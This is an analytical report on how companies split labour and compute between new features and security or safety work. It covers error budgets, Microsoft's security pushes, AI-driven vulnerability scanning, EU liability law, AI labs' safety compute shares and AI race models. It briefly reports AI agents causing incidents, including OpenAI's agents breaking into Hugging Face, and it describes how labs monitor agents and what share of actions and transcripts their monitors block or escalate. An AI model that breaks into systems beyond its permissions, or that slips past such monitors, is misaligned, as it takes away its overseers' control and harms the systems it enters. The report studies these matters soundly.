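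Halting releases does not necessarily shift labour into hardening. Under Google's example policy, a team "may" put more resources into reliability, depending on what caused the failures. Google Cloud (2018) warns that, in the worst case, developers keep building features during a freeze without releasing them. Agents could make this much worse, because they might produce hundreds of changes during a two-week freeze that all go out together when it ends. These documents give guidance and don't measure how many hours teams moved, so there is reason to expect that error budgets affect the hardening share but little evidence that they do.

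Error budgets work well for faults that are frequent and quickly visible to users. They miss most security failures, because an attacker can copy a customer database without interrupting the service. Serious attacks are also rare. If a flaw has a 2% chance of leading to a breach in any month, a team that ignores it has a 78% chance of getting through a year unharmed. A breach discovered after five months also falls outside a four-week error-budget window. Exempting security fixes from a release freeze lets teams ship them but gives teams no reason to write them.

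A firm could give security its own budget, for example by halting feature work when too many known serious flaws have gone unfixed for more than 30 days. This would measure neglected work directly rather than waiting for harm, but it would miss flaws nobody had looked for.

### Orders from the top

Executives can shift labour to security much faster than a standing rule can. In January 2002, after computer worms spread through flaws in Microsoft's products, its chairman, Bill Gates, told staff to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The next month the Windows division stopped developing features, and about 8,500 people took security training, reviewed old code and tested it. Microsoft had planned for the work to take a month, but it took nearly two and cost more than $100 million.

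For those two months, close to 100% of the division's labour went to hardening. Averaged over two years, that is about 8%, so a short push can add less than a modest permanent share. Microsoft reported that Windows Server 2003 needed fewer than half as many serious security bulletins in its first year as Windows 2000 had. The push probably contributed to the drop, but a comparison of two products can't show how much. Microsoft later made security reviews a required part of development, which may have mattered more than the push.

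Microsoft's current security drive, the Secure Future Initiative, also followed an attack. The company launched it in November 2023, after a China-based group had broken into its email service and read US government messages, according to Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*. In *Security above all else* (2024), Microsoft ranked security above all other features and tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security plans and milestones. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual performance portion of these leaders' bonuses would depend on security. TechRepublic reported that Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review and required its leaders to assess progress weekly and update the board quarterly.

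The main figure for labour is hard to interpret. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024), published that September, puts the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. *Securing our future* (2025), published seven months later, gives the same number but adds that they worked for 11 months, which comes to about 31,000 years of work. The initiative was already about 11 months old at the time of the first report, so the second seems to leave out the work done since.

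Microsoft employed about 228,000 people in mid-2024, so 34,000 would be 15% of its staff and a larger share of its engineers. Microsoft almost certainly moved many of them to security work, but some must have worked on security before the initiative, and without a figure for that earlier work we can't tell how many moved.

The results mostly measure activity. By April 2025, 99% of Microsoft employees had completed mandatory security training, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative*. In November 2025, Microsoft's head of security reported steady progress in every area, according to Chambers's *Microsoft makes 'steady progress' with Secure Future Initiative*. Neither finding shows that attackers now succeed less often. Paying leaders for security milestones may also repeat the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, since completed training is much easier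 to count than flaws that employees avoided introducing.

Incidents have stopped work at an AI company too. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 to build more safeguards, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents involving its agents, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). A pause frees chips and researchers, but safety's share of the company's work rises only if some of them move to safety work or the capability work actually stops.

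### When attacks become cheaper

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm should usually spend more on security as attacks become more likely to succeed. Something close to a test of that prediction began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) judged that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to organizations such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The project began with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic invited about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

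It is less certain how far the model itself changed the threat. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was harder to judge. Across 21 notable organizations, reported serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations may have found more simply because they searched more. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages at finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

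It matters less for the hardening share whether a better model or a bigger budget caused the surge in searching, because searching is itself hardening work. But if the credits caused most of the rise, the extra work may fade when they run out.

Mozilla's Firefox browser team is the best-documented case of a team that both found and fixed flaws in its own software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes the team working around the clock from February 2026 on flaws found with AI. Firefox 148 fixed 22 flaws found with an earlier Claude model, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. These counts don't show which features, if any, the team postponed, but the long hours suggest that its agents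 needed human help.

*'Nobody's Ready'* (Holmes, autumn 2026) reports that Vijay Rayapati, chief executive of the business software startup Atomicwork, told roughly 30 engineers to drop everything and prioritize security after a series of incidents in 48 hours. In October, researchers raced to patch a major AI-discovered flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large part of the web, while details leaked and attempted attacks surged (Booth, 2026, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*). Emergencies like these pull people off features, but it's not clear whether they stay off them once the emergency ends.

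The data-protection company Rubrik made a change that may last longer. Mythos Preview found so many possible flaws in its code that the company rebuilt its review process instead of adding human reviewers, according to SC Media's *Rubrik rebuilds code review pipeline after AI model finds numerous security flaws* (2026). A dedicated team built software around the model to supply business context and narrow the findings to those that mattered. Rubrik chose not to automate every repair, preferring automation it could trust for critical problems.

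### Found is not fixed

Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table combines its public counts from May and November 2026, as given by Openwall (2026), Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and Anthropic (2026). A candidate is a possible flaw that a model has found but nobody has checked yet.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
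| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,450. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic's count doesn't cover installation.

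*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, by the security company VulnCheck (2026), puts the number of fixes much lower, at 217. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the numbers differ because VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never replied to the report. The larger number seems the better measure of repairs. Neither number includes the fixes Glasswing's partners made to their own products, since outsiders mostly can't see those fixes, so 12% is not a success rate for the whole programme.

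VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has some interest in being critical, but its comparison over time points to a real problem. Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. VulnCheck says that when a finding waits too long, somebody else finds the flaw first. Users could still benefit if the other person repaired the flaw, but some of the compute and checking was wasted.

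VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. That could mean most were never very dangerous, or that maintainers patched them in time. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to know how attackers treated similar flaws that nobody had reported.

Human review is the first bottleneck. By November, security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws, or 17%, and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has lacked the capacity to report many confirmed flaws. By May, some maintainers had already asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

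In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which sends findings to maintainers who sign up, without a human reviewing them first. Maintainers get reports sooner but have to check their accuracy themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

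Few projects have documented the work of handling scanner reports as carefully as curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge range of software. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 vulnerability reports from the scanner on 5 November. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five of them to be real vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Some suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often people had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote.

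Of the 45 reports, 41 described something worth fixing, but the problems were so minor that Stenberg may reconsider taking part. The scanner increased the amount of hardening work at curl, although it's less clear that this was the best hardening the team could have done in the same hours. The pattern was similar in June, when a security engineer spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Daniel's week* that this gave the team 22 issues, one of which it was treating as a confirmed vulnerability at the time.

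Good bug reports can strain maintainers more than bad ones, because a credible report requires action while a bad one can be dismissed quickly. LWN reports that curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-written ones. By May, the reports were much better and were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was working longer hours than ever, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2026).

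Agents can write patches for flaws as well as find them, though the early results for patching are mixed. Researchers at 1Password, which makes a password manager, had two AI models write 6,080 patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Tarre (2026) reports in *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* that 53.9% of the patches failed to fix the flaw, added a new one, or both. Only 26% fully solved the problem, so a reviewer would read about four patches for every good one. But six vulnerabilities are a small sample, even with thousands of patches, and neither model was among the strongest available by late 2026.

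Repairs go faster when the people who own the code also run the agents. Businesses patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to firms fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a coordinated disclosure process.

OpenAI also launched a security agent, Aardvark, in late 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft use internal agents to find and repair flaws, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary that sells open-source software to businesses, had repaired 400 open-source vulnerabilities through its Lightwell project by October 2026, according to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). That is far fewer than the tens of thousands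 of candidate vulnerabilities, but another thousand repairs would probably help users more than another ten thousand candidates. A company that wants to use cheap AI labour to make open-source software safer might do better to pay for maintainers' time than for more scanning.

### What the law requires

Law can give a firm reason to spend more on security before any attack happens, by making it bear more of the harm an attack would cause. In the earlier example from Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm that bore a quarter of a possible $10 million loss did best to spend about $118,000 on security. If new liability rules made it bear half, the best amount would rise to about $581,000, and an attack's chance of success would fall from 45% to 32%. These figures are theoretical, and there is little evidence yet of the effects of the European Union's two new laws.

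The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Under the Act's staged timetable, the duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The duty includes products already on the market.

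In December 2026, the Act mainly requires firms to report. Reporting takes staff time, but more of that time goes to monitoring and paperwork than to making products safer. Firms don't have to report the thousands of flaws that AI scanners find unless attackers are exploiting them.

The duties most likely to shift engineers to security work start on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must design products securely, test them regularly and release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Firms may already be reassigning people in preparation, but the deadline alone doesn't show that they are.

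The new Product Liability Directive works through compensation instead of fines. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to show that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update within its control.

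The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. Someone hurt by a hacked medical device could have a claim, but someone whose address leaked from a shop's database would have to use other laws. I therefore expect the directive to raise the hardening share most in cars, medical devices and household equipment, and hardly at all in much ordinary business software.

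Neither law covers open-source software that people develop outside any commercial activity, so volunteers like curl's don't take on these duties. But the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers that find a flaw in an open-source component to tell its maintainers and to share a fix if they have written one. That could bring paid labour to open-source projects, where repairs are slowest. The ban on releasing products with known exploitable flaws could also make it expensive for firms to leave many findings unrepaired. Some firms might respond by scanning less, since the ban covers only known flaws, and regulators would then have to rely on the Act's separate duty to test.

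## How much of their research do AI companies spend on safety?

In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. This is one of the few measured safety shares an AI company has published, and it is probably a low estimate.

Anthropic released the figure that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much research AI does and how closely the company oversees its agents. Anthropic considers compute worth tracking partly because it is one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

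### What the 6% covers

The total is the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. The safety part excludes work that advances both capability and safety, as well as the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous use. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports these exclusions in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

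The first exclusion could lower the safety share a lot. If a tenth of the remaining 94% served both purposes, counting half of that work as safety would raise the share from 6% to about 11%.

Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share doesn't measure its total safety effort. For example, one alignment experiment used about $18,000 of compute. It ran nine agents in parallel, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and most of its compute spending went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A thousand such experiments would have cost about $18 million, or at most about half a percent of Anthropic's spending on research and training compute that year.

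A single week is also a short time to measure. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute, with 60 training a large model, 34 on other capability research and 6 on safety. If the training run ends and the company moves those chips to serving customers, safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 15% without anyone doing more safety research.

The 6% figure shows that dedicated safety research used a small part of Anthropic's research compute that week, but not how many people worked on safety. To judge whether that was enough compute, we would need to know how much risk another unit of safety compute would remove. A second measurement with the same method, preferably over several months, would show whether the share was rising or falling.

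### From research compute to all compute

Safety research makes up a smaller share of a company's total compute than of its research compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier AI company, which spent at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers. If all of that were research and 6% of it went to safety, safety would receive a little over 4% of compute spending.

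The conversion is rough because Gan's figure measures money while Anthropic's 6% measures compute, and because spending that doesn't serve paying customers can include internal uses besides research. But the 73% suggests that an AI company could increase safety research without taking much from its customers.

Gan's model compares the two possible sources of the extra compute. If a company takes chips from customers, those customers get less service immediately. If it takes them from capability research, it delays both better models and the date when research is finished and its chips can serve customers. Which loss is smaller depends partly on how large capability research already is.

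In one of Gan's examples, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. On that assumption, moving 5 percentage points of total compute from capability research to safety slows capability research by about 5% if it started with half the compute, but only 3.5% if it started with 73%. In Gan's baseline, once capability research has more than about 64% of the compute, taking compute for safety from it sacrifices less than taking it from other uses, even if customers could use every chip that research later frees.

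In the same model, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Safety would then have 9% of research compute, 1.5 times the share Anthropic reported. The AI Futures Project invented these starting shares for an example, so they aren't evidence of what any company does.

Companies that devote the same share of their compute spending to safety research can also spend very different amounts on it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 2.4 times as much as Anthropic.

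Even total research spending is uncertain for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, because both receive compute from parent companies that also use AI for products such as advertising and recommendations. Epoch AI tries to separate frontier AI and basic research from that ordinary business, but says the boundary is unclear. A broader definition of research would lower the share spent on safety, even if the safety work itself didn't change.

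### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's figure for automation measures work instead of compute. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, but Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of it.

Anthropic based these numbers on about 15,000 model-development tasks drawn from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

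Using Claude to rate its own work makes it practical to measure thousands of tasks, but Claude could misjudge how much a person contributed, especially if the important decision was made in an unrecorded conversation. The rise since February seems too large to be mostly grading error. Although Claude leads 26% of the work, it may account for less than 26% of the progress, because the work people still lead may include the hardest decisions.

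Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12% for AI-driven research, and press reports disagree about what it means. IT之家 reports that safety work used about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research, compared with 6% of the compute for all research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of research compute.

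If IT之家 is right, safety took 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research, twice its 6% share of all research compute. AI-driven research could then have used no more than about half of all research compute, because 12% of half is already 6% of the total. If EconoTimes is right, AI led about a quarter of the work, while AI-driven research used about an eighth of the compute. That comparison is loose, since the measurements cover different periods and "led" may not mean exactly the same as "AI-driven".

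IT之家's account is more detailed, but EconoTimes also mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, which would require measuring that share first. Both reports describe the 6% in the same way, so the disagreement doesn't affect it.

### The cost of guarding agents

OpenAI has published a different kind of safety figure, the compute cost of monitoring. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this.

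The 20% is measured against the compute used by the monitored work, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to safety. If a job needs 100 chip-hours, monitoring adds 20, which is a sixth of the new total. If the system covers 30% of the company's work by compute, it adds 6 chip-hours to every 100 and makes up 5.7% of the total. Monitoring's share of total compute therefore depends as much on how much work OpenAI monitors as on the 20%.

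Guarding a system and doing safety research are both ways to use compute for hardening. A monitor protects the work it watches, and the company has to pay to run it again on the next job, while safety research can produce a method that protects many later models. In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers every later risk.

Monitoring compute also grows with the amount of risky work, so a company that doubled its risky experiments would double its monitoring. If it counted monitoring as safety research, it would appear to have doubled its research effort without learning anything new. This is a good reason to report the two separately, as Anthropic did when it left its classifiers out of the 6%. A company that runs dangerous agents today still needs as much monitoring, because it can't wait for future research to make them safe.

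According to Anthropic's figures, little of this oversight work reaches people. In August, one system checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents carried them out and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines finished work and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. It sends about 50 of the most urgent to human reviewers, or roughly one in every 2,000 marked transcripts.

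The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely tried anything dangerous or that the monitor missed many attempts. Anthropic could learn more by planting known dangerous actions and counting how many the monitor caught.

OpenAI's August announcement also described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, the company strengthened its research systems and ran its own attacks on them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Safety's share of compute could have looked unusually large if measured in those two weeks, partly because so much capability work had stopped.

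### Cheaper research labour needs more compute

AI makes research labour cheaper, but researchers still need chips to test their ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on the size of this change. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens.

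METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, with other causes probably more important in late 2025. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

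Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's access included training compute figures for each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own analyses of AI speed-ups, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The result may not apply to other companies, since Google reported no significant acceleration of its own research in October.

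METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But companies also use compute for many smaller experiments to find which ideas are worth including in a large training run. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this research compute explains much of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI.

Tadepalli uses a simple model of progress in AI software:

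progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Labour includes work by both people and AI, and compute means the chips available for research. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling compute alone speeds it up by 37%. Doubling both doubles the speed of progress.

In this model, the value of another unit of compute is proportional to (labour/compute)^0.55. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, an extra chip becomes about 2.1 times as valuable, because more ideas are waiting to be tested. If chips still cost the same, the company should keep adding them until research compute has also quadrupled.

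Progress is then four times as fast. Labour contributes a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9, which is a 55:45 split on a logarithmic scale. Splitting METR's 80% in that ratio gives 44% for AI's direct effect on labour and 36% for the additional compute. This is why Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

Both numbers could be reasonable answers to different questions. If Anthropic added research chips only because AI had made them more useful, then AI caused the whole effect, including the part that came through compute. But someone deciding whether to limit research compute would want to count that part separately, because a limit on chips could prevent it.

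Tadepalli's argument also depends on how easily a company can get more chips. Suppose the price of the next chip doubles whenever the company doubles its research compute. A fourfold gain in labour productivity would then justify only about 1.6 times as much compute, and AI's direct share of the acceleration would rise from 44% to about 62%. Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute, but we can't infer from that how much it added.

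A company with more chips needs a smaller labour gain to reach the same speed. In the model, labour must become about 3.5 times as productive to double software progress if compute is fixed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, guesses that doubling overall AI progress would take about a fivefold speed-up in labour.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the necessary labour gain higher, at 4 to 9 times at first and perhaps 10 times by now, since researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner. Overall progress also depends on training compute, so if only software speeds up, its pace has to more than double. The labour gain has to be larger still, because labour is only one input to software progress. The estimate is very uncertain, and it would be lower if Anthropic had expanded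 its research compute as Tadepalli suggests. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

### Why the labour and compute shares can move apart

Cheaper labour can change safety's share of compute even if its share of staff stays the same. A hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them working on safety, and initially gives safety research 6% of its compute. AI then makes capability researchers four times as productive but safety researchers only twice as productive, perhaps because safety results are harder to check. Chip prices stay constant, so the company expands compute in each area in proportion to its effective labour, as Tadepalli's argument implies.

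| | Capability research | Safety research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, before and after | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Labour after AI (in researchers' work at the old pace) | 3,200 | 400 | 11% |
| Compute before AI (units) | 94 | 6 | 6% |
| Compute after AI (units) | 376 | 12 | 3% |

Safety research has twice as much compute as before and makes progress twice as fast, but its share of compute has halved. A reader who looks only at the last column might think the company had cut safety research, and the staff numbers don't show that capability research sped up twice as much as safety research did.

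The outcome is worse for safety if the company can't get more chips. Under the same assumptions, but with total compute fixed at 100 units, safety's compute falls from 6 units to about 3. Safety progress speeds up by only about 9%, while capability progress more than doubles. Safety researchers would have better AI assistants but fewer chips for testing what those assistants suggest.

This example assumes that the company values further progress in either field as much as it did before. A company that treated safety and capability as complements would have reason to move chips towards safety if capability advanced faster. It could also lower safety's share of compute without harm if the safety projects it most needed were short experiments that used few chips.

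Anthropic's caveat that safety research needs less compute may become less reassuring as AI improves. A safety team with few people and few ideas to test may not need more compute. Once agents can propose hundreds of plausible experiments a week, the same team could easily run short, even if its share of compute stayed at 6%.

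## Does competition between AI developers reduce the safety share?

In most formal models of an AI race, competing developers take more risk than they would under a common rule, and adding competitors usually makes this worse. The models assume that safety work slows a company down, that finishing first brings a large reward, and that customers and staff don't reward safety. These assumptions are only partly true of AI companies. In some models, rivals also respond to easier safety work by going faster, which matters if AI agents are about to make safety work easy.

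### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

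A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

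*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* = 3 and *e* = 1, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster for *µ* = 3, using the formulas for all three information cases that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

| Capabilities each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
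|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Its own | 15% | 50% | 17% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 54% | 33% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous here. When every team knows where it stands, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead over the second team allows, which is very little in a close race. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk, but they seldom win. For the same reason, adding teams can reduce the danger in that case if capability matters enough.

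Other researchers dispute the result about information. *Information in risky technology races* concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help, at least in the early, uncertain stages of development. The model also treats safety as a degree of caution that uses no labour or compute, so it can't show how a company would divide either.

### When cheaper safety turns into speed

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added that division. Each player buys compute and splits it between performance (*X_p*) and safety (*X_s*):

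performance = *B* × *X_p*^*β*

safety = *A* × *X_s*^*α* × performance^(−*θ*)

A player's chance of winning is its share of all players' total performance. A player's safety is the odds against it causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. In the main version of the model, any player can cause a disaster that harms all players. The parameter *θ* measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

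When identical players can all buy cheaper compute, safety falls if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and rises if *θ* is smaller. Jensen and colleagues found this reliable pattern by solving the game at many parameter values, but they did not prove it as a theorem.

To see why, suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a company that uses 10 units of compute on safety and 90 on performance doubles the 90 to 180. If *θ* is 2, it needs 40 units of safety compute to stay as safe as before, so its safety share has to rise from 10% to 18%. If *θ* is 0.5, it needs only about 14 units, and the share can fall to 7%. Cheaper AI labour for both kinds of work could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous.

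Suppose that agents double only the safety productivity *A*. The next table shows the results from the same formulas for two identical players, with *θ* = 1 and a disaster that harms each player by as much as the prize is worth. Before the doubling, each player has a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

| | Before | Safety work twice as productive, same spending | After both players adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
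| Chance of a disaster | 19% | 10% | 14% |
| Safety share of compute | 60% | 60% | 43% |

The players spend 50% more on performance and less on safety, which cancels about 40% of the safety gain. The race is still safer than it was at the start, even though the safety share falls.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, in which a safety breakthrough makes AI safer at any given level of performance. Firms in the model respond by building riskier, more capable systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit.

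A safety breakthrough still reduces risk if companies have already reached a level of performance that would be prohibitively expensive to exceed. Breakthroughs may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already going as fast as they can. If companies are somewhat careful, a small breakthrough may only encourage them to go faster, and only a large one is sure to reduce the risk.

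This effect can occur without competition. *Notes on risk compensation* analyses a single lab that chooses how far to push capability, *C*, after others have done an amount *S* of safety work. In the example below, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and life without AI at 1, and each unit of capability adds 1. Its best choice is *C* = *S* − 1, but *C* is capped at 3 in this example.

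| Safety work | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% |

At first, safety work makes catastrophe more likely, because it makes the lab willing to build something it would otherwise have left alone. Once the lab reaches its limit, more safety work reduces the risk. Aviation probably followed the same pattern. Almost nobody would fly if aircraft crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer, since passengers gain little when pilots take more risks.

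If the lab thought life without AI was as bad as a catastrophe, it would exactly cancel each safety gain, keeping the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 37%, until it reached the limit.

Cheaper safety work speeds up a company's AI development only to the extent that worry about accidents was holding it back. If a chip shortage was the limit, cheap safety agents should mostly reduce risk, provided they don't free up chips for capability research. If the company had delayed a model because safety tests were unfinished, agents that finish the tests sooner would also bring the release forward.

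### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the model closest to a choice of safety share. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When there are more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. Splitting the same total resources among more firms therefore brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous.

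When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. This can be rational because a firm that stays out is still harmed if AGI goes badly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI gives the winner 100 and a 50% chance that every firm loses 200. On average the winner loses 50. But if three rivals will race regardless, a firm that stays out expects to lose 100, while one that joins with a one-in-four chance of winning expects to lose 87.5.

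Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work alongside capability work. In a crowded race, they make AGI more dangerous. If we treat cheap AI labour as extra resources for every firm, then in this model it could make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of firms.

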